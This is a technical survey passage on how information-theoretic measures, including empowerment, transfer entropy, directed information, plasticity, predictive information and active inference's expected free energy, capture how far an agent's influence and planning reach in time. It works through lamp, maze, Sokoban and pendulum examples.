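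*The Geometry of Empowerment* and *Scaling Empowered Agents* instead measure how much the agent's choice of skill reveals about a future state a random number of steps ahead. The process continues at each step with probability $\gamma$, so the average distance is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 9 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. *The Geometry of Empowerment* interprets this quantity as the average time an agent saves in reaching future states by committing to a skill. It therefore measures how quickly the agent can reach a state, not how long the agent's effects last.

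A discounted measure can saturate too. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) considers $K$ skills in a deterministic world. If their paths never share a state after the start, the information is $\gamma \log K$, however close together the paths run. With 16 skills, that is 3.6 bits for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 3.96 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and both values depend only on the researcher's choice of $K$ and $\gamma$. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the actions makes nearby paths overlap, so the measure again reflects how far apart the skills lead. The researcher chooses the timescale in each of these versions, so the measure cannot show how far ahead the agent's influence extends.

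### Chaos and mixing

A chaotic system can amplify an agent's action before erasing it, because small differences grow rapidly while the system stays within a limited range. One example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step, with any whole part dropped. Each step shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left and removes the first. If the agent sets the first ten digits once and chance fills in the rest, the number still carries $10-n$ bits of the agent's choice after $n$ steps, and none after ten.

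If an observer can read only the first digit, the agent has a full bit of influence over what the observer sees at every step up to the ninth, and none at the tenth. The first digit at the ninth step was originally the tenth digit, and setting it changed the starting number by only about a thousandth. An agent a thousand times more precise could set about ten more digits, which would extend its influence by only about ten steps. More generally, the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, and each extra digit adds fewer steps when differences grow faster.

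This is consistent with the finding of Tiomkin and colleagues that sensitivity to the agent's actions raises empowerment. Their calculation uses the straight-line approximation, so it captures how differences grow but not the later stage, when they fill the whole available range. They note that the dynamics amplify the system's noise in the same way as the control signal. Chaos also limits the influence of a single early action much more than that of an agent that keeps acting. For example, their controller balanced a double pendulum, which can behave chaotically, with both links upright by applying torque only at the joint between them.

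A mixing system gradually loses information about its starting state, whether or not small differences grow. In the lamp, a simple example, the flip probability sets how fast this happens. If the lamp flipped 1% of the time, one command would carry 0.559 bits after ten steps, more than a command to the original lamp carries after one. If it flipped 40% of the time, only 0.001 bits would remain after two steps. With the same cutoff, the same agent would therefore have a very different reach depending on the lamp's flip probability.

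### What happens when researchers vary the horizon

Short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead an agent to different actions (*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, 2025). Experiments that vary the horizon therefore show which horizon is useful for a particular purpose, but that horizon may not match how long the agent's influence lasts.

Schneider and colleagues trained agents to seek high empowerment in a grid and then retrained them to reach particular cells. With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, they used each possible cell as a goal in turn, for a total of 835 retraining runs. Intermediate horizons helped more than very short or very long ones. Performance depended on $n$ but hardly at all on the discount $\lambda$. When they used PPO, a more advanced algorithm, and retrained the agents on randomly chosen goals, training on empowerment first gave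 no clear improvement.

Another series of experiments used neural cellular automata, which are grids of simulated cells that all update using the same small neural network. Grasso and Bongard (2022), in *Empowered Neural Cellular Automata*, evolved automata to grow from one cell into a square on a 25-by-25 grid in 50 steps. They treated each cell's signal as its action and the average signal of its four neighbours as its sensor reading. In some runs, they also selected for high mutual information between actions in the first 25 steps and sensor readings in the last 25. Over 25 runs of 2,000 generations each, automata selected for both shape and mutual information came closer to the square on average than those selected for shape alone.

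Grasso and Bongard called their choice of time periods arbitrary. The follow-up, *Selection for short-term empowerment accelerates the evolution of homeostatic neural cellular automata* (2023), examined the delay between action and sensor reading. It found that selecting for empowerment over a short delay sped up the evolution of automata that can keep themselves stable.

Grasso and Bongard measure empowerment as the mutual information between the signals cells actually sent and received, without maximizing over possible actions or intervening. Since all the cells follow the same rule and grow together, some of that information could come from their shared development rather than from one cell's effect on another. A short delay may therefore help evolution find stable shapes without showing how long a cell's influence lasts.

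Anthony and colleagues tried to make the horizon gradual instead of choosing the best one. They suggest that a human player plans a few moves exactly and has only a vague idea of what comes later. Their method takes each sequence of $n$ actions and works out where the agent might be after a further $m$ steps, with all continuations equally likely. This is lagged influence for a whole sequence, with later actions chosen at random. The method then groups sequences whose possible futures overlap into "strategies" and selects from each strategy the sequence that contributes most to the estimated empowerment over all $n+m$ steps.

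One test used a puzzle based on the game Sokoban, in which a player can push boxes but not pull them. One box blocked a doorway, and the player had no goal. With $n=4$ and $m=3$, the program had to keep two of the 256 possible sequences. In about 95% of the results from 1,000 runs, the player pushed the box either to one side of the door or into the doorway. With $m=5$, which extends the horizon by two steps, the player put off clearing the door. In 93% of the results, it followed a single new pattern, standing below the box without moving it. From there it could still push the box to either side later, which gave it 38 reachable states (5.25 bits) instead of the 31 (4.95 bits) it would have after clearing the door.

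In a harder puzzle with three trapped boxes, the player had about 268 million possible 14-step sequences, only 13 of which fully freed a box. The program kept four sequences per run. Over 100 runs, it freed the three boxes as far as possible 81%, 43% and 69% of the time, respectively. No 14-step sequence could fully free the box with the 43% rate.

The same paper's test based on Pac-Man shows most clearly why a longer ordinary horizon may not help. Three ghosts chased the player through a maze, and the score was the number of steps the player survived. With $m=0$, which is ordinary empowerment, increasing $n$ from 1 to 4 did not improve survival, because this measure counts ending up caught as one more distinct outcome, worth as much as a state with every route still open. With $m=1$, the player began to avoid the ghosts, and each further increase in $m$ raised the average score. Larger values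 of $n$ then helped too, apart from an unusually good result at $n=2$, which Anthony and colleagues attribute to one starting position in the maze.

A controller with a short horizon can also produce behaviour that lasts much longer than that horizon. The pendulum controller that Tiomkin and colleagues built used a horizon of only half a second. Its motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the controller swung the pendulum back and forth with growing energy until it reached the upright position after about 13 seconds. Treating the half-second horizon as the controller's reach would leave out almost all of that process.

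### The cost of looking further ahead

With $k$ actions per step, there are $k^n$ possible sequences over $n$ steps, and an exact calculation has to consider all of them. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) lists every sequence separately for each combination of the agent's state and beliefs. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent with up to nine actions looks five steps ahead, so there can be as many as 59,049 sequences. That horizon was a compromise between letting the agent consider entering other rooms and keeping the calculation feasible.

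Anthony and colleagues reduce the number of action sequences by extending them one step at a time and keeping only one for each state the agent can reach. In the 11-cell corridor, the program never keeps more than 11 sequences, so it examines at most 33 at the next step, compared with 59,049 for a full ten-step list. In a world without chance, the result is still exact, because the agent can reach the same states after any two sequences that end in the same place. With noise, the program has to group sequences with similar outcomes, which makes the result approximate. Anthony and colleagues did not apply the shortcut to the additional $m$ steps of the soft horizon, where the amount of computation still grows exponentially.

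For continuous systems, the linear approximation avoids enumerating action sequences. It needs only a matrix of how strongly each later state responds to each earlier action. Half a second of pendulum control in one-millisecond steps involves 500 actions, and even with two choices at each step there are far too many sequences to enumerate.

Neural networks can also estimate empowerment. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) extends the method of inferring an agent's actions from where it ended up. Its network predicts the actions one at a time from the starting state, the final state and the previous action, so it never has to assign probabilities to all $k^n$ sequences at once. Because the predictions ignore any further dependence on earlier actions, the estimate can fall below the true information. If these errors build up over longer sequences, the estimated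 curve may flatten while the agent's real empowerment is still growing.

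## Transfer entropy, directed information and predictive information

Calculating empowerment requires knowing what every available action would do, including the ones the agent never takes. For a wild animal or a stock market, researchers usually have only a record of what happened. Several measures work from such a record. They describe the influence a system exerted, which may be much smaller than what it could have exerted.

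The best known is transfer entropy, which dates from 2000. It is the amount by which one process's past improves the prediction of another's next step, for someone who already knows that second process's own past. With $A$ for the agent's actions and $S$ for the lamp's states, the formula given by Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, becomes:

$$T_{A \to S} = \sum p\left(s_{t+1}, s_t^{(k)}, a_t^{(l)}\right)\log_2 \frac{p\left(s_{t+1} \mid s_t^{(k)}, a_t^{(l)}\right)}{p\left(s_{t+1} \mid s_t^{(k)}\right)}$$

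Here $s_t^{(k)}$ stands for the lamp's $k$ most recent states up to step $t$, and $a_t^{(l)}$ for the agent's $l$ most recent actions. The fraction compares a prediction of the lamp's next state that uses the actions with one that doesn't.

Including the lamp's own past removes much of the overlap between two records that doesn't come from one influencing the other. Schreiber simulated a chain of elements, each responding only to its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbours then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because no information was passing between them.

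If an agent tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to press "on" or "off", its transfer entropy to the lamp is 0.531 bits, the same as its empowerment. If it always presses "on", its transfer entropy is zero, because its actions never vary and so can't improve any prediction. Its empowerment is still 0.531 bits, since it could press "off" at any time.

Transfer entropy from agent to lamp can also be zero when the agent is controlling the lamp. Suppose the agent turns the lamp on whenever it finds the lamp off and otherwise leaves it alone, which keeps the lamp lit 90% of the time. The lamp's current state determines the agent's action, so knowing the action doesn't improve a prediction of the lamp's next state. Transfer entropy from lamp to agent is 0.469 bits per step, so treating transfer entropy as a measure of control would wrongly imply that the lamp controls the agent.

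If the record includes the full state of the world, one-step transfer entropy cannot exceed the agent's average one-step empowerment in the states it visits. A high value is then good evidence of influence, but a low value is weak evidence of what the agent could do.

### Profiles over time and distance

To see how far influence extends in time, one can compare an action with the lamp's state $n$ steps later, given the lamp's past up to the moment of the action:

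$$T^{(n)}_{A \to S} = I\left(S_{t+n};\,A_t \mid S_t^{(k)}\right)$$

If the agent sets the lamp by a coin toss and then leaves it alone for a long time, the values match the lagged influence in the previous section, because the toss randomizes the lamp's setting as an experimenter would. If the agent instead tosses the coin at every step, the values drop to zero after the first step, because each command overrides the previous one.

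The result depends on which part of the lamp's past one holds fixed. If one instead holds fixed its past through the step before the outcome, the profile is zero at every lag beyond one, even for the agent that leaves the lamp alone, because the lamp's latest state already contains whatever remains of the action.

Neuroscientists also vary the lag, but to find how long a signal takes to travel. *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* estimates the physical delay as the lag with the highest transfer entropy. *Causal interactions between amplitude correlation and phase coupling in cortical networks* tried lags from 1 millisecond to 5 seconds and found peaks at 208, 180 and 176 milliseconds in three frequency bands. A peak shows when an effect arrives, but not how long it lasts.

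The same method works across space. For example, the first lamp in a row might be lit or dark at random at each step, while every other lamp copies its left-hand neighbour's previous state with a 10% chance of error. Transfer entropy from the first lamp to the lamp $j$ places along is zero except at a lag of exactly $j$ steps. At that lag it is 0.531 bits for the nearest lamp, 0.079 for the fifth and 0.008 for the tenth. These values show how quickly influence fades with distance, and the lags show that it travels one lamp per step.

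Other researchers had estimated such speeds from time-delayed mutual information, but one example implied communication faster than light. Schreiber attributed this to the shared history of distant parts of the system, which lets them partly synchronize without exchanging information at the time. His preliminary results suggested that conditioning on that history removes the paradox, but this is computationally very hard with many variables.

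A profile can also fade because the chosen outcome leaves out too much. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (Dubnov, 2026) simulated a four-limbed walker whose limbs could receive readings of the forces on the other limbs. After the walker lost one limb and its central control signal, those readings improved predictions of a limb's next command by an average of 2.28 bits, but the standard deviation across training runs of the predictor was 2.32 bits, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The walker also strayed less from its path than one whose limbs sensed only themselves. Yet the readings gave no stable advantage in predicting a single later measure of how well the walker performed.

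### Hidden causes, redundancy and joint effects

Suppose a dog barks at every flash of lightning, and the thunder follows a few seconds later. If lightning strikes at random in half of all intervals, the barking predicts the thunder perfectly, while the thunder's own past doesn't help predict it. Transfer entropy from dog to thunder is then 1 bit per interval. Conditioning on the lightning, as Schreiber recommends for common causes, reduces this to zero, but that only works for causes that were recorded. In data from a sleeping patient with apnea, Schreiber found more transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, and he notes that both could have been responding to an outside trigger.

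Redundancy produces the opposite error, making an agent seem less influential than it is. An agent that turns the lamp on and off in strict alternation determines the lamp's state except when a fault occurs. Transfer entropy is 0.211 bits if the lamp's past includes only its latest state. It falls towards zero as more past states are included, because they reveal the alternation and so make the agent's next action predictable.

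Transfer entropy is harder to interpret when two sources act jointly. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, built two examples from exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One example is equivalent to a faultless lamp with a single button that reverses its state and is pressed at random half the time. Neither the presses nor the lamp's past alone gives any information about whether the lamp is lit, but together they determine it exactly. Transfer entropy measures what the presses add once the lamp's past is known, which is 1 bit. Measuring what the lamp's past adds once the presses are known would assign that whole bit to the lamp instead. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither source alone and that transfer entropy overstates the flow.

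This example seems less damaging for measuring reach. Someone who can see the lamp has one bit of control through the button, while someone who can't see it has none, as the earlier empowerment calculation showed, so 1 bit is the right answer for the person who can see it.

The other, more serious example works like a hallway lamp with a switch at each end. Two people set the switches at random, and the lamp is lit if the settings differ. Transfer entropy from either person to the lamp is zero, even though only these two people affect it. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on the other person's actions, gives 1 bit to each person, for a total of 2 bits, although the lamp can hold only 1.

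James and colleagues attribute the problem to conditioning. Conditioning on the lamp's past removes information that the past and the actions both carry, which is why the alternating agent's influence disappeared. It also adds information that appears only when the two are combined. They consider it natural to count only the information unique to one source, but in 2015 there was no widely accepted way to measure unique information.

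They also mention an older criticism, that transfer entropy can't distinguish direct influence from influence that passes through something in between. This matters for mapping the connections in a brain, but much less for measuring reach, because indirect effects count too.

### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani's information flow avoids the problem of hidden causes, because an experimenter imposes the actions. From an action to a later state, it is:

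$$I(A \to S') = \sum_a p(a) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid \hat{a})\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid \hat{a})}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s' \mid \hat{a}')}$$

The hat again marks an imposed value, and $p(a)$ is how often the agent normally picks each action. Intervening removes any relationship that comes from a common cause (*Direct and Indirect Effects*, 2019), so the flow from the dog's barking to the thunder is zero.

The four lamp agents compare as follows, in bits per step:

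| What the agent does | Transfer entropy, long record | Information flow | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for on or off | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Always presses "on" | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Alternates on and off | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Turns the lamp on only when dark | 0 | 0.003 | 0.531 |

Intervention corrects the figure for the alternating agent but barely corrects it for the agent that watches the lamp. That agent leaves the lamp alone 90% of the time, and since the lamp is usually lit, pressing "on" at a random moment rarely changes anything. Only maximizing over the action frequencies captures its full influence.

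The result also depends on which other variables the experimenter holds fixed, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out. To isolate direct influence, the experimenter must fix enough of them to block every indirect path. In the hallway, the flow from one switch to the lamp is zero if the other switch varies at random and 1 bit if the other switch is held fixed. The paper also defines the flow across $j$ cells of a cellular automaton. This gives a distance profile like the one for the row of lamps, but based on intervention.

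*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed system. It adds that Ay and Polani's measure has no chain rule, so one can't generally split a flow into parts that add up to the whole. The first objection matters when studying how a brain normally works, but it matters less when measuring an agent's potential reach, which depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently.

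### Directed information and plasticity

In 1990 James Massey proposed directed information to describe two parties who exchange signals over many rounds. If $X_i$ comes before $Y_i$ in each round, the directed information from $X$ to $Y$ over $n$ rounds is:

$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i};\,Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the new information that $X$'s signals so far provide about $Y$'s latest signal. James and colleagues describe the total as essentially a sum of transfer entropies, with the same flaws. Its advantage is that the two directions add up exactly to the ordinary mutual information between the two records:

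$$I(X_{1:n};\,Y_{1:n}) = I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) + I(Y_{1:n} \hookrightarrow X_{1:n})$$

The hooked arrow marks the direction in which only signals from earlier rounds can have an effect. For the agent that turns the lamp on when it is dark, the records of actions and lamp states share about 0.469 bits of mutual information per step. All of it is directed from the lamp to the agent, so none of it reflects the agent's influence on the lamp.

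The information flowing back to the agent also indicates how far one can trust a record of its actions and the responses to them. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) shows that if little directed information reaches the actions from the rest of the system, the recorded responses are close to those an experiment would produce. The rest of the system includes unrecorded causes, so one can't confirm from the record alone that this condition holds.

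Abel and colleagues, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extended directed information to any two windows of time and used it to define an agent's plasticity, the influence of its observations on its actions. They wrote $\lambda$ for the agent and $e$ for the environment:

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda, e) = I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}) \qquad\qquad \mathfrak{E}(\lambda, e) = I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d})$$

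The second quantity is the empowerment of a particular agent, given how it actually behaves. Maximizing this quantity over a set of possible agents gives the capacity-style version. Plasticity likewise has a version maximized over a set of environments.

The agent and the environment have the same mathematical form here, since each receives one kind of signal and produces the other. Swapping their labels turns the agent's plasticity into the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, the influence of Alice's moves on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

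The rule that the two directions add up to the mutual information also leads to a trade-off. Over the same $n$ steps, with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $|\mathcal{O}|$ possible observations:

$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda, e) + \mathfrak{P}(\lambda, e) \le n\,\min\left(\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2|\mathcal{O}|\right)$$

The lamp has two visible states, so the sum is at most 1 bit per step. Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse has the most to learn at one end of the row, where the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and can learn nothing new from it. The trade-off applies only when both quantities cover the same periods, so an agent could alternate between learning and acting. In *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) derives a related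 limit for agents that exchange everything with the world through a single link of limited capacity. If the link's record can hold at most $b$ bits, the information flowing in the two directions can't total more than $b$ bits.

The trade-off concerns the influence an agent shows in its behaviour, so it doesn't prove that an agent can't both adapt to its surroundings and control them. Measured this way, the agent that watches the lamp has no empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026) provide a similar case in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*. They optimized an agent's plasticity in a world with two states and two actions, and ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The optimal agent always takes the same action in the same state, so its actions add no information beyond the state, and its empowerment is zero even if it could act otherwise.

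In a larger test, Lucas and Precup gave the agent a choice between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random place. The agent went to the random room, which gave it the most to react to. Plasticity counts any response to an unpredictable event, whether or not the response is useful.

Plasticity also leaves out some learning. Abel and colleagues show that it is zero in any deterministic environment, because the observations couldn't have been different. A novel that changes the course of someone's life would add nothing to their measured plasticity if its text is treated as fixed. They suggest that a version based on the agent's beliefs or memories could avoid this, since events can still seem random to an agent with a limited memory.

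### Predictive information

The measures so far concern influence. For prediction, the basic quantity is predictive information, the mutual information between a process's past and its future:

$$I_{\text{pred}} = I(X_{\text{past}};\,X_{\text{future}})$$

Predictive information sets a limit on how well anyone could predict a process from its own history. As Dubnov notes, it has no causal direction, because an outside command can make two processes predictable without either affecting the other.

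In 2001 William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby distinguished three ways that predictive information can grow as the recorded past gets longer, with an unlimited future to predict.

Predictive information can approach a fixed limit, which is 0.531 bits for the faulty lamp if nobody touches it. Once the lamp's current state is known, older records don't help predict its future.

Predictive information can also grow with the logarithm of the record's length $T$. This happens when the past slowly reveals a fixed number of unknown quantities, such as the bias of a coin. Each quantity contributes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 T$ bits. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, 100 tosses provide about 2.7 bits about all future tosses, and 400 tosses provide about 3.7. Older data always adds information, but each further bit requires four times as many tosses.

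The fastest growth follows a power law, proportional to $T^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It occurs when no fixed list of quantities describes the process, as in learning an arbitrary smooth curve, where more data keeps revealing finer detail. If $\alpha$ is one half, a record four times as long provides twice as much predictive information. A long memory therefore helps prediction much more than in the other two cases.

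The share of past information that helps predict the future still shrinks towards zero in all three cases. The record of 400 coin tosses contains about 290 bits on average, of which fewer than 4 help predict later tosses.

None of these laws determines how far ahead one can predict. A signal that repeats exactly every 365 days has at most $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits of predictive information, which is enough to predict it forever. The biased coin's predictive information grows without limit, but each toss stays uncertain. To find how far ahead prediction reaches, one has to measure how much information the past provides about the single moment $n$ steps ahead. For the untouched lamp, this equals the lagged influence at every step, so looking at the lamp once provides as much information about its later state as setting it does.

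### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

That agreement depends on the agent having a switch. Someone who watches the lamp through a neighbour's window can predict it equally well and has no influence over it. Csaky proves that the gap between prediction and control can be as large as one likes, using three simple worlds:

- The agent sees a hidden value of $n$ bits at the start, but its actions have no effect. It knows the value perfectly and has zero empowerment.
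- The agent never sees the hidden value, but can set an unrelated display to any of $2^m$ patterns. It has $m$ bits of empowerment and learns nothing about the value.
- The agent overwrites the thing it is supposed to predict with a fixed value. It then predicts perfectly, without any information about what was there before.

Csaky also calculated how agents with different aims would behave in such worlds, with 4 hidden bits and 8 irrelevant ones. An agent that maximized empowerment set the irrelevant bits, and could then name the hidden value only one time in 16, the same as chance. An agent that minimized its final prediction error overwrote the target, and did no better when asked for the original value.

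These worlds show that neither prediction nor control places a general limit on the other. The two may still usually rise together, as Csaky's *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) had proposed for agents with limited resources, while allowing for exceptions of this kind. The proposal is plausible for animals, which mostly need to predict the things they act on, but constructed examples can't show how common the exceptions are.

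### How much sensing control requires

Although prediction and control can come apart, some kinds of control do require information. In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound for an agent that tries to make an uncertain state more certain. Let $X$ be the state beforehand, $A$ the action and $Y$ the state afterwards, and let $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$ be the reduction in entropy. Then:

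$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A)$$

The first term on the right is the largest reduction possible, from any starting distribution, when the action does not depend on the state. The second is the information the agent's action contains about the state. For each bit of reduction beyond the first term, the agent therefore needs at least one bit of information about the state.

The faultless lamp from the earlier example has a single button that reverses its state, and it is equally likely to start lit or dark. An agent that can't see the lamp can't make the lamp's state more certain, whether it presses or not, so the first term is zero. An agent that sees the lamp can press only when it is dark, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty and uses one bit of sensing. If the agent misreads the lamp 10% of the time, the lamp ends up dark 10% of the time. The uncertainty then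 falls by 0.531 bits, which equals the information the action carries about the lamp's initial state.

With separate "on" and "off" commands, a blind agent can remove the full bit of uncertainty about the lamp by pressing "on". This is the overwriting in Csaky's third world. The bound therefore requires an agent to sense its surroundings only when it cannot override them. Sensing doesn't guarantee control, because an agent that sees the lamp perfectly has a full bit of information but no effect if its button is disconnected. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the agent gets the outcome it wants, since it is zero both for a lamp that is always dark and for one that is always lit.

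When disturbances keep growing, the agent has to go on sensing. Dubnov gives the standard condition for linear systems, in which $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which a deviation in direction $i$ grows at each step if nobody corrects it. To keep the system stable, the controller must receive information at a rate $R$ that satisfies:

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1} \log_2|\lambda_i|$$

If a single deviation doubles at every step, the controller needs to receive more than one bit per step. Under the theorem's assumptions about noise and coding, a controller that receives less will eventually lose control, however powerful its motors are.

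## How far ahead an agent's model looks in active inference

Active inference starts from what the agent expects, whereas an observer can compute all the measures described so far without knowing those expectations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of how brains perceive and act, and researchers also use it to build artificial agents. Its counterpart to reach is temporal depth, or how far into the future an agent's model represents the consequences of action.

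In active inference, an agent's model is a generative model, which describes probabilistically how hidden states of the world produce the agent's observations and respond to its actions. When the agent receives an observation, it uses the model to infer how likely each hidden state is. Researchers call these probabilities beliefs, even in systems that have no thoughts.

In active inference, an agent's model treats the observations it prefers as likely, so going hungry counts as a surprise, and the agent acts to avoid surprises. For example, Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2018), in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, simulated a reader who had to judge whether a sentence was happy or sad. They made the simulated reader expect to be wrong about 54 times less often than right or undecided, so it kept reading until fairly confident.

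To decide what to do, the agent compares policies, which are sequences of actions. Each policy $\pi$ has a score called its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{t+n}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(o_\tau)\right] - I(S_\tau;\,O_\tau \mid \pi)\right)$$

Here $P(o_\tau)$ is how strongly the agent expects, and therefore prefers, an observation. The first term is how undesirable, on average, the observations expected under the policy are. The second is the information those observations are expected to give about the hidden state, so the agent values learning for its own sake. This form assumes that the agent makes exact inferences from its observations. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, also write the score as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes, and ambiguity is the uncertainty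 about outcomes that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state.

The horizon is $n$, the number of steps in the sum. Nothing that happens later affects the score.

### Longer plans, slower levels and beliefs about future beliefs

The most direct way to increase temporal depth is to score longer plans. *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* deals with settings that need plans of tens to hundreds of steps. As with empowerment, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of steps. One maze in *Sophisticated Inference*, with 64 locations and five actions, had about 10 billion possible paths over four steps and a million billion over six. The program evaluated only several hundred of them, because it abandoned any branch whose probability fell below 1 in 16.

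A model can also have slower levels, where one state sets off a sequence of states at the level below. Friston and colleagues compare this to a clock, whose second hand completes a circle for every tick of the minute hand. The lower level of their simulated reader dealt with where to look within a word, and the upper level with which of six four-word sentences it was reading. The reader could therefore anticipate words it had not reached, but its policies covered only the next action, such as looking at another part of the word or moving to the next word.

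Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, distinguish "temporal stability", the slow timescales of the upper levels of an agent's model, from "temporal thickness", how far ahead the agent can project its own course of action. For example, a geologist who knows that a mountain range will last for millions of years has a very stable belief but does not plan that far ahead.

Planning also becomes deeper when an agent allows for what it will learn on the way. Standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, like the open-loop version of empowerment. Sophisticated inference uses a recursive score instead, which *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) sets out in essentially this form:

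$$G(o_\tau, a_\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(o_{\tau+1})\right] - I(S_{\tau+1};\,O_{\tau+1}) + \mathbb{E}\left[G(o_{\tau+1}, a_{\tau+1})\right]$$

The last term is the average score of the agent's next choice across the observations it might have made by then. The agent therefore has beliefs about its own future beliefs. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) cites a proof that the recursive scheme finds optimal policies for any finite horizon, while the standard scheme does so only for single-step plans.

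### A maze with a cue

A small maze shows what the recursion adds. A rat starts at the centre of a T and makes two moves. One arm holds food and the other gives a shock, and the food is equally likely to be in either arm. Once the rat enters an arm, it stays there and gets the same outcome again. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the food.

Suppose food has a cost of −2 bits, which means that the rat expects it four times as strongly as an empty place. A shock costs 6 bits, and the centre and the cue cost nothing. A rat that plans one move ahead scores the options as follows:

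- Staying at the centre costs nothing and gives no information, for a score of 0.
- Visiting the cue costs nothing and gives 1 bit, for a score of −1.
- Entering an arm has an average cost of 2 bits and gives 1 bit, for a score of 1.

The rat that plans one step ahead prefers the cue only for the information it gives. The connection between the cue and the food lies beyond its planning horizon, so it would be just as attracted to a sign showing the result of a coin toss in another building, if its model included the coin.

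A rat that plans two moves ahead and takes into account what it will see can be sure of reaching the food after visiting the cue, so the cue scores −1 − 2 = −3. Active inference makes the probability of each choice proportional to $2^{-G}$. The one-step rat therefore chooses the cue with probability 50%, while the two-step rat, if it always takes the best second move, chooses it with probability 78%.

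The difference matters more when the cue is unpleasant. If visiting it costs 1.5 bits, the best scores for each first move are:

| How the rat plans | Stay | Visit the cue | Enter an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two moves, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two moves, allowing for what it will see | 0 | −1.5 | 3 |

Only the last rat visits the cue. The longer plan alone doesn't help, because with a fixed plan such as "cue, then left", the rat has to choose the arm before it has seen the cue.

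Friston and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 32 trials each, in which the food was always on the left after the first few trials. The rat with a horizon of two steps chose the cue confidently and began going straight to the food at trial 16. The rat with a horizon of one step was less sure about the cue and switched sooner, at trial 10, which did it no harm because the food had stopped moving. When the cue was made mildly unpleasant, the two-step rat still used it, while the one-step rat stayed at the centre and learned nothing. Another one-step rat, which valued reward but not information, found the cue and the centre equally attractive even when the cue was not unpleasant.

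### Empowerment in the same maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, used a similar maze to connect active inference with empowerment. Their agent can go left, go right or visit the cue, and it can observe cheese, a shock, or a sign pointing left or right. It plans only one step ahead and starts with the cue because the cue provides 1 bit of information. Wilson and colleagues calculated one-step empowerment in three situations and treated the values as degrees of agency:

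| Situation | What the actions lead to | Empowerment in bits | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right have the same mixture of cheese and shock, while the cue gives a sign | 1 | Intermediate |
| In an arm | Every action repeats the last observation | 0 | Zero |
| After the cue | Cheese, a shock and a sign, each from a different action | 1.585 | High |

The abstract attributes these differences to changes in the structure of the agent's generative model, but in the calculation the model stays the same and only the agent's situation changes. An agent that solves the maze perfectly goes from intermediate to high to zero agency in two moves, so the labels describe places in the maze better than kinds of agent. The planning horizon is always one step, so the experiment doesn't test temporal depth either.

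Its more useful contribution is a set of distinctions, including one between objective and subjective empowerment. Objective empowerment depends on how the environment actually responds to each action, while subjective empowerment depends on how the agent believes it responds. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button, believing it works, has only subjective empowerment over the traffic lights. A prisoner who doesn't know that the cell door is unlocked has only objective empowerment over leaving.

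True empowerment is what the agent can actually do, given its mistaken beliefs and the limits its preferences place on its choices. Wilson and colleagues have no way to calculate it. They illustrate the effect of preferences with a footballer who could kick the ball anywhere but has only one real option in front of an open goal. If they counted only the actions an agent would choose, their cheese-seeking agent would always have zero empowerment, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. They therefore use subjective empowerment and let the agent choose freely among all its actions.

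The paper gives the agent accurate beliefs about the maze's probabilities and treats its subjective and objective empowerment as equal. But an observer who knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits from the start, since the three actions then lead to three different observations. Visiting the cue raises the agent's empowerment by 0.585 bits because the agent learns where the other moves lead, as with the single-button lamp whose starting state was unknown. The visit doesn't change what those moves do.

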